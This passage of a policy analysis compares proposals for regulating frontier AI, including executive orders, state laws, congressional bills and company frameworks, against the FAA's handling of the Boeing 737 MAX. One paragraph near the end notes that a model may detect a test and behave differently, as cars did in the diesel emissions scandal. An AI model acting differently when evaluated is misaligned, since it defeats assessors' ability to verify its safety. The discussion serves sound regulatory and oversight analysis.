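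He signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that it gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer may ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that this period comes before release to selected "trusted partners", which is earlier than public release, though some news reports described it as 30 days before release. Agencies must devise classified tests of a model's hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers. Mondaq notes that the order has no criteria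 for choosing the trusted partners.

According to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, the order states that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits what officials can do under the order but not under other laws, and they soon used one of those other powers. CSIS reports that on 12 June the government issued an export-control directive that barred people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. Parekh says this took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, and that the government then limited access to OpenAI's. The ban on foreigners affected Americans too, possibly because a company cannot easily check every user's citizenship.

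The framework was due by 1 August, but the administration had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system. The public did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether participating developers could still share their models with foreign governments. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal regulation by the advocacy group ARI, says the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI wants the government to be the central regulator, so its complaint does not stem from opposition to regulation. In December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported a deadline of 31 December for external auditors.

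If Conner and ARI are right, the United States now has a form of licensing, even though the president's order said it would not create one. A company can find it hard to refuse an officially voluntary framework, especially when it has just seen the government restrict a competitor's products.

The June restrictions give some support to the case for government as the primary regulator. Officials acted before anybody had died, whereas the FAA let the MAX keep flying for more than four months after the Lion Air crash. But acting quickly doesn't guarantee a good decision, and outsiders have little basis for judging this one. They cannot tell whether the government ended the restriction on Anthropic because the company had fixed something, the two sides had struck a bargain, or officials had changed their minds. The evidence on regulatory capture is also mixed. The administration softened its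 order after executives objected, then within weeks restricted two of the industry's leading companies. Published criteria would let people see whether it treats every developer alike.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, New York's signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois approved Senate Bill 315 in 2026. All three require developers of the most powerful models to write and publish a safety framework, assess whether their models could cause a catastrophe, and take measures to prevent one. Developers may redact the published framework. The bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage, a threshold that each of the two MAX crashes would have exceeded.

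The laws differ most on outside checks. Illinois requires developers to use a third-party assessor, while California and New York only require them to disclose whether they used one. According to CSIS, New York's bill originally required outside evaluation but the signed version dropped it after fierce opposition, and California's legislators added a similar requirement in July 2025 and then removed it. New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California's deadlines depend on how severe the incident is. California protects employees who report dangers, but New York's RAISE Act does not.

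In September 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and no state has revived the idea. CSIS finds that the strictest bills have failed, while those resembling existing industry practice have become law. Legislators may have learned what was workable, or companies may have gotten the laws they wanted. Either way, requiring what careful firms already do has some value, because a firm can no longer stop doing it when a competitor gets ahead.

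These laws come close to the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, but no agency can send weak rules back. ARI objects that the current state laws do not guarantee that a framework is adequate. A company can comply by following a framework that requires little of it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes how California's law relies on companies to manage their risks and disclose their evidence, and on government bodies to verify what they say. A year after the law passed, California still had to settle which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The report also urges the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. These are large gaps in a law whose main purpose is to produce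 evidence. The law was in force when Anthropic published its August report, yet the public learned of the private estimate through METR, to which Anthropic had chosen to give access.

Few people understand AI well enough to regulate it, and some of them move into government or AI companies. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined the California office that handles incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Similar moves between the FAA and the aviation industry raised suspicions of regulatory capture. But the field is so young that a state would probably struggle to find experts elsewhere.

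### What nobody outside can check

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can hold back a model | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The developer | The developer, and outsiders it invites | The developer | The framework and redacted reports |
| California and New York | The developer, on subjects the law lists | The developer, and outsiders if it chooses | The developer | The framework, possibly redacted |
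| Illinois | The developer, on subjects the law lists | The developer and a third-party assessor | The developer | The framework, possibly redacted |
| Federal government since June 2026 | Officials | Officials, partly with classified tests | Officials, in practice | Very little |

Only the federal arrangement lets someone other than the developer hold back a model, but it may miss the risk that METR examined. The Congressional Research Service observes that the June order deals mainly with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The order also focuses on models that a company is about to share with others, whereas the acceleration at Anthropic came partly from unreleased models that the company was using internally. Airlines cannot use a new airliner until the FAA approves it, but an AI company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. A government could therefore control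 every release and still learn about this danger late, from a company with commercial reasons to say little.

Companies and officials both have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Anthropic does not want its rivals to learn from what it discloses, and the government does not want attackers to know what its tests measure. But METR could at least announce that Anthropic had withheld evidence and say which findings depended on it. The federal decisions have no public counterpart to METR, although officials could let a congressional committee or outside experts with security clearance confirm that they had applied the same criteria to each company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full report. Congress could ask to see the administration's framework at the same time.

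## Aviation and finance as models for regulating AI

Most plans to replace the federal government's improvised control of AI releases are modelled on an existing regulator. In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal law. Anthropic based its framework on the FAA, and Google based its on FINRA, the supervised self-regulatory organisation for US securities brokers. By December, members of Congress had added three major proposals. The 737 MAX is a useful test for all these plans because the FAA had the power to stop that aircraft and did not use it in time.

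### What the companies propose

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He proposes requiring a qualified third party to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three dangers. The government could block a model if the results showed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

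The tester could be a government agency, which Amodei likens to the FAA, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Either would be stricter than the FAA's treatment of Boeing, because Amodei would keep the developer's staff out of the official testing. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing's own unit.

Amodei's plan is also narrower than the FAA's system because the government could block a model only for one of the four listed risks. He wants this limit, along with protections against political favouritism, so that officials cannot use safety as an excuse to punish a company they dislike. But the government could not block a model over a danger that nobody had thought to list, and such dangers are the hardest for a regulator to catch.

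OpenAI built its framework for governing frontier AI around recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated copy of the framework, calls this the document's "spine". Under the framework, federal testing would be compulsory and private assessors would have a role, but the government could not block a release because of a bad result. The testers would have roughly the power the NTSB had in 1972, when it could recommend a safer cargo door for the DC-10 but not order one.

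*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that Thomas proposed the FINRA model in April and that Google adopted it in June. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded, federally supervised standards body to be running by the end of the year. Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, for a regulator reporting to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. In early December the administration was still making release decisions itself.

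### The bills in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the three congressional proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ mainly in who tests the models and whether developers need permission in advance.

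The FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original version in July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes its tiers. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue that had also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. Trahan has since revised the bill, which still sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

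Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would introduce licensing, so developers would need approval to release an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argues that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. He also praises the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Under both his bill and Trahan's, private verification organisations would do the testing.

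The SAFE AI Act goes further by putting government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models against government standards before internal use and before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and the department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could limit how fast a company's models improved. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "No industry gets to police itself". Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, put more weight on clear rules and an outside check on the companies' work.

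Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. In June 2026 Amodei thought another year or two of progress would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which would be by June 2028, a month before those measures began.

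| Design | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who can block a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Left open in his essay | A government agency or authorised private assessors | Government, for four risks | Company proposal |
| OpenAI's framework | Federal government, building on CAISI | Federal government, with private assessors | The developer | Company proposal |
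| Google and Hassabis | An industry body under federal supervision | Left open | Left open, though models would have to meet the standards | Company proposals, with a similar Treasury plan under White House review in July |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Private verification organisations | Government | Revised bill, not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Government, through licensing | Private verification organisations | Government | Bill, not passed |
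| SAFE AI Act | Government | Government evaluators inside companies | Government | Discussion draft |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block models, but would also have overridden state AI laws. By December, none of the three main proposals would override a stronger state law.

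### The case for leaving developers in charge

None of the three leading developers now argues against federal regulation, so the best case for leaving them the main role comes from two objections that Amodei raises and then answers. The first, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be burdensome without making anyone safer. The second is the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. An early regulator therefore has to guess what will go wrong.

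Amodei thinks that when Anthropic gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, items that turn out to matter little may take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while the list omits some of the largest risks. He says this has happened repeatedly within the company. The percentage is illustrative, but the problem is believable for a new technology. Congress would find it much harder to rewrite a law than Anthropic does to rewrite its own framework when it learns something.

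Those who favour developers can add that officials have used their powers over AI without publishing criteria, which makes it hard for companies to know what would satisfy them. Compliance may also be hardest for small firms. In an announcement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, supporters of the original FRONTIER Act praised it for sparing smaller developers unnecessary red tape. A cautious government might therefore require developers to disclose their tests and incidents, leave release decisions to them, and legislate only when a specific danger becomes clear. Anthropic held roughly this position until 2026.

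The argument is stronger against detailed rules than against outside checks. Nobody needed a regulation specific to MCAS to ask what would happen if its one sensor failed. The Collingridge dilemma is also a reason not to wait, since a technology may be too widespread to control by the time a government understands its harm. Amodei changed his position in 2026 because he thought Anthropic's Mythos model had made the danger to computer security clear.

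Flexibility can also let developers weaken their own safety commitments. In ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Haykel and Kimball claim that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its commitments in the past two years. ARI campaigns for government standards and may be counting some reasonable revisions as retreats. But without an outside standard, the public has no agreed way to judge which changes are reasonable.

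### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield try to use the industry's expertise without letting companies check themselves. Their scheme works as follows.

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and leaves the method open.
2. Private organisations develop ways of achieving that result. Each applies for a licence and has to persuade the government that its approach works.
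3. The government requires every company in the industry to hire a licensed regulator. A company may choose among them and switch later.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements and monitors its clients. It might, for example, analyse data from self-driving cars to detect risky behaviour. It can also fine a client or revoke its permission to operate.
5. The government audits the results and suspends or cancels the licence of any regulator whose clients fall short.

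Clark and Hadfield want these regulators to compete on cost and efficiency. The regulators should not be able to compete by being lenient, because the government holds all of them to the same results. Clark and Hadfield hope profit will attract engineers and investment to regulation, which has far less of both than AI development. In 2017 Google's parent company alone spent $16.5 billion on research and development, nearly three times the whole budget of the US National Science Foundation.

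They interpret the MAX as a failure of both self-regulation and government oversight. They cite a 2015 government audit of the FAA's delegation programme, which found that one inspector responsible for nearly 400 people had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year, or about 2 percent. As a remedy, they imagine a manufacturer turning its safety staff into an independent company that the FAA oversees. The FAA might set this company the goal of guaranteeing that new aircraft are safe and that "typical pilots can be trained to use the platform within a day".

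That goal would have exposed one of Boeing's weakest assumptions, that pilots would react within four seconds. To show that ordinary pilots could cope after a day's study, the safety company would have had to test some of them in a simulator with MCAS misfiring. But Clark and Hadfield wrote the goal after the crashes had shown that pilots' reactions mattered. An agency that set a different goal in 2012 might have learned nothing about MCAS.

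Credit rating agencies, private firms that grade the safety of bonds, show the risk of relying on private regulators. From the 1970s, the companies that issued the bonds paid for the grades. Banking and investment rules relied on these grades, but the government barely supervised the agencies, which gave top grades to many of the securities that collapsed in 2008. After errors damaged its reputation, Standard & Poor's gave more optimistic ratings than its competitors. Officials could not credibly threaten to withdraw an agency's approval, because so many regulations depended on its grades. The FAA similarly cannot credibly threaten to withdraw Boeing's ODA.

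Medical devices offer a more hopeful example. Five countries accept an audit by one approved private auditor instead of each conducting its own, and officials observe some of the audits to check the auditors' work. The number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, which shows that manufacturers liked the arrangement, though Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to say whether it worked.

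Frontier AI lacks one of the conditions that the scheme needs. Clark and Hadfield picture a government overseeing five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, so each regulator would have 100 to 200 clients and could afford to lose one. Suppose instead that six frontier developers shared three regulators. Each regulator would have two clients, and if they paid equal fees, upsetting one would put

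1 ÷ 2 = 50 percent

of its income at risk. A regulator in that position has much the same reason to be lenient as the auditors whom Gujarat's factories hired. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that competition is hard to sustain with only two or three companies, which also rules out their scheme for large airliners. The government could assign regulators to companies, as the researchers did in Gujarat, but then the regulators would no longer be competing for clients.

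Clark worked at OpenAI when he and Hadfield wrote the paper, and he later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei now suggests regulatory markets as one way to organise testing under his plan.

### Auditors who check claims

Brundage and colleagues give private auditors a more limited job. The auditors would verify a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with existing standards, but would not write the rules or block a model. Brundage and colleagues distrust companies "grading their own homework", but they also don't want to depend entirely on governments having enough skill. The MAX case supports both concerns. Boeing's approval staff were not independent enough, and the FAA's Boeing office, with 24 engineers, did not understand the system it was approving.

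They define four levels of assurance according to how much an auditor must take on trust. The first is the best of current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more confidential information and lets them rely less on the company's statements. The top two levels, including the one that could rule out serious deception, are not yet feasible. An auditor working at the lower levels might have missed Boeing's internal hazard assessment, particularly if the auditor did not know it existed.

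Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors, similar to the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. This would help to prevent lenient auditing, but it would also add another organisation that has to pass on what it learns. On the MAX, even groups inside a single agency failed to share important facts with each other.

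ARI objects, more practically, that no independent private market for such work exists yet. Haykel and Kimball want the government to do the checking itself at first and hand it over gradually if capable private assessors emerge. Even then, officials would approve the assessors and could step in when they failed. Delegation is usually justified on the grounds that the government lacks its own experts, but their plan requires the government to have experts from the start, so it depends on hiring people whom AI companies also want.

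### A FINRA for AI

Thomas thinks the government will never be able to compete for AI engineers under ordinary civil service rules. A good one costs roughly $1 million a year, which only an industry-funded body could pay. Congress could in theory give an agency the same freedom over pay, along with industry funding and faster rulemaking, but it has never done so. It has repeatedly given these powers to supervised industry bodies, including those for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

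His second reason comes from constitutional law. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any agency that regulates AI will be subject to political control. A private non-profit board would be outside the president's control. This addresses one of the industry's fears about government regulation, but if the board became too friendly to developers, voters could remove it only by electing people who would change the law or the supervising agency.

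Much therefore depends on how board members are chosen. Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three, as at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of each group. With FINRA's numbers, five industry governors could block any candidate. Developers would not control the board, but they could keep out anyone who seemed likely to be hard on them. Thomas accepts this because he wants governors whom the industry respects.

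The body would write the rules, and a government supervisor would have to approve them. The supervisor could also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and impose its own if the body failed to respond adequately. Thomas considers this threat necessary because an industry body would otherwise write only the minimum the law required. The body's examiners would audit a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and models that developers used only internally would also have to pass safety tests. The body would handle lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the supervisor would usually handle suspensions and large fines.

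Some of his suggestions address the pressure that Boeing's engineers described. Each developer would have designated safety officers, who would meet as a committee and could report new risks directly to the board. They might need a licence from the body to sign off on tests. A safety officer who lost her job for refusing to sign would still have a licence that other developers recognised. Boeing's unit members have had no equivalent licence, and they would have few other places to use one because there are only two large manufacturers in the world.

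Money would come from a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would make the body less dependent on any one developer. Suppose that these companies took in $100 billion a year from AI, an invented round figure. A charge of 0.2 percent would raise

0.002 × $100 billion = $200 million,

enough for 200 engineers at $1 million each. That is more than eight times the number of engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing when it certified the MAX.

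Thomas also expects developers to want strict enforcement against their rivals, because each rule costs some companies more than others. This may be optimistic, since a handful of companies that meet regularly could also learn not to report each other, knowing that a company that reports a competitor one year may be examined itself the next. Nuclear operators policed one another partly because an accident at any plant threatened all of them. FINRA lacks that advantage, and many brokers with records of misconduct find new jobs in the industry it oversees.

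In September, twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders to give the government, not AI companies, the power to set binding safety standards. In their letter, which ARI (2026) published, they wrote that "tech companies cannot be allowed to set their own rules" for safety. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and opposed any federal law that would replace strong state laws with weaker ones.

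The letter does not mention Thomas, and his design might technically satisfy it, because no rule would take effect without the government's consent. The disagreement is over who writes the first draft. Thomas wants the industry body to write it because its staff will know the technology. On the MAX, however, the FAA started from Boeing's description of MCAS and took years to discover what was missing. A supervisor who only reviews drafts can correct what they contain more easily than what they leave out. The supervisor would therefore need technical staff who could write a rule themselves, even if they seldom had to.

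Such a body needs legislation to bind developers. Thomas suggests the president could start with a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act, which can shield cooperating companies from antitrust claims. Until Congress acted, a developer could decline to join, and the body would have little more power over it than the chemical industry's association had over firms that ignored Responsible Care.

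### How far AI resembles aviation

All of these designs depend on the regulator having something definite to check. FAA engineers compare an aircraft with rules that the agency has refined over decades, including limits on how often a dangerous failure may occur. There is no agreed acceptable failure rate for a frontier AI model, or even an agreed way to measure one. Without such standards, an FAA for AI could end up approving paperwork without establishing that a model is safe. Self-regulation has the same problem, since a company cannot show that its model is safe enough if nobody has defined "safe enough".

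An assessor can run exact copies of an AI model thousands of times, while each test flight needs an aircraft, a crew and good weather. But rare failures are still hard to find. If a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 ordinary tasks, an assessor who tries 10,000 of them has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it happen. If customers then give the model ten million tasks a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. Testers can improve their chances by choosing tasks that are likely to cause trouble, provided they can guess which ones those are.

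A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Clark and Hadfield cite the diesel emissions scandal, in which carmakers installed software that recognised an official test and made the car run more cleanly. Engineers intended that deception, but a model could do the same without anyone at the company planning it, so an honest developer and an honest assessor might both be wrong about how it behaves. This is a reason to prefer assessors who can examine a model's training and internal workings over those who see only its answers, whether they work for industry or government.

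The aviation industry also learns from accidents, and airlines make enough flights for a dangerous aircraft such as the MAX to stand out. AI regulators can count smaller incidents, such as the break-ins during the summer's tests, but they have no record of catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. This is a serious problem for regulatory markets, in which the government is supposed to judge private regulators by results. The government can count car crashes and punish a regulator whose clients have too many, but it cannot wait for several AI disasters to find out which regulator is worst. Developers also cannot cite an absence of disasters as a good safety record, because disasters would be rare in any case.

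Speed favours industry more clearly. The FAA usually needs three to five years to approve a new version of an existing aircraft. Amodei points out that by 2026 AI models were writing most of the software at the leading AI companies, though four years earlier they could hardly program. A regulator working at the FAA's pace would approve models long after newer ones had replaced them. Developers can respond faster, and so perhaps could an industry body or evaluators working inside the company. But a regulator that can hold a product back does not have to work as fast as the developer, and the SAFE AI Act would let officials limit the speed of development.

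Holding back a product is harder when customers can get a similar one elsewhere. An airline cannot secretly fly passengers into Chicago on an unapproved foreign airliner, but Thomas concedes that no scheme will stop a determined person from using a foreign AI model. He would ban cloud companies from hosting models that had not passed the American tests, which would cover most business use. Foreign competition also weakens domestic self-regulation, because American companies' promises do not bind developers abroad.

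Frontier AI has few enough developers that a government could assign a permanent team to supervise each one directly. It also has more developers than the two companies that dominate large airliners, which makes the most severe penalties easier to use. If the FAA had banned all new Boeing aircraft, many airlines would have had to wait years for an Airbus. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, customers could switch to OpenAI's or Google's. This difference favours government as the primary regulator, as long as the government doesn't itself depend on the restricted company.

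The government is weaker on expertise. The FAA fell behind Boeing even though the federal government has certified aircraft since the 1920s. CAISI would start with less experience and, as Thomas notes, belongs to an agency that has never been a regulator. This shortage is a reason to bring in industry-funded examiners or private assessors, but a poor reason to leave the final decision to developers, because a regulator that knows less than Boeing can still refuse approval until Boeing answers its questions.

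The difference between aviation and AI that most favours government regulation is who gets hurt. A crash mainly kills people who chose to fly, and other passengers can then avoid the airline or the aircraft. If someone uses an AI model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims will have had no dealings with the developer, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. Liability to third parties, as in the SAFE AI Act, would give developers a reason to protect those people, but only up to the amount a developer could pay. Amodei expects that the most powerful systems may soon resemble material for nuclear weapons more than aircraft, and that they might then need stricter controls than he proposes. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied one crash after another, which is not an acceptable way to learn about a danger that could kill millions at once.

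### Each design and the MAX

To do better than the FAA, a regulator would have needed to discover the enlarged MCAS before approving the MAX, or ground the aircraft after the first crash. The table gives a rough judgement of how each design would have performed if aviation had adopted it in 2012.

| Design | Would outsiders have found the enlarged MCAS? | Who could have stopped the aircraft? |
|---|---|---|
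| Developers in charge | Unlikely, since Boeing would not have had to show anyone | Boeing |
| Amodei's plan | Possibly, if Boeing had to submit the aircraft again after the change | Government, if the listed risks covered the fault |
| OpenAI's framework | Possibly, on the same condition | Boeing, before release |
| Regulatory markets | Probably, if the government's goal covered ordinary pilots | The private regulator, or the government that licensed it |
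| Thomas's industry body | Possibly, through its examiners or Boeing's safety officers | The body before approval, usually the supervisor afterwards |
| FRONTIER Act | Possibly, depending on the date of the yearly audit | Government |
| MONITOR Act | Possibly, during the tests for a licence | Government |
| SAFE AI Act | Probably, if the evaluators inside Boeing shared what they learned | Government |

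To do better than the FAA, an independent assessor would have needed Boeing's internal analyses and a rule that any significant change restarted the review. Boeing's safety assessment did not make clear how MCAS worked, so an assessor who received only that document would have been as badly informed as the FAA. A yearly audit held just before Boeing changed MCAS in 2016 would have missed the change, and the next one might have come only weeks before the FAA issued the certificate in March 2017.

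Evaluators inside the company would have had the best chance of hearing about the change to MCAS while engineers were still discussing it. But FAA test pilots heard about it in 2016, and their colleague reviewing the safety assessment never found out. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could fail in the same way unless someone were responsible for combining their observations. Thomas's safety officers are another option. When a Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, a safety officer could have taken the question to people outside the company.

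Better information would have made less difference after the first crash. FAA staff had already estimated that an unrepaired fleet would keep crashing, and the agency had full authority to ground it but chose to wait for new software. All three bills, and Amodei's plan, would leave a similar decision to government officials, who might also wait. Thomas's design would usually have left the decision to the government supervisor too. Airbus might have pressed for a grounding, but as a foreign company it would have had no vote or seat on the industry's board.

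A rule agreed in advance might have helped more than a new decision-maker. For example, the FAA could have committed to grounding any airliner whose estimated risk passed a published limit, unless the agency's head publicly explained why it should keep flying. ARI wants a clearly defined procedure for restricting dangerous AI models, and Amodei wants protection against officials blocking a model without good reason. Published limits would make it harder for officials to do that, or to leave a dangerous model in use without explaining why.
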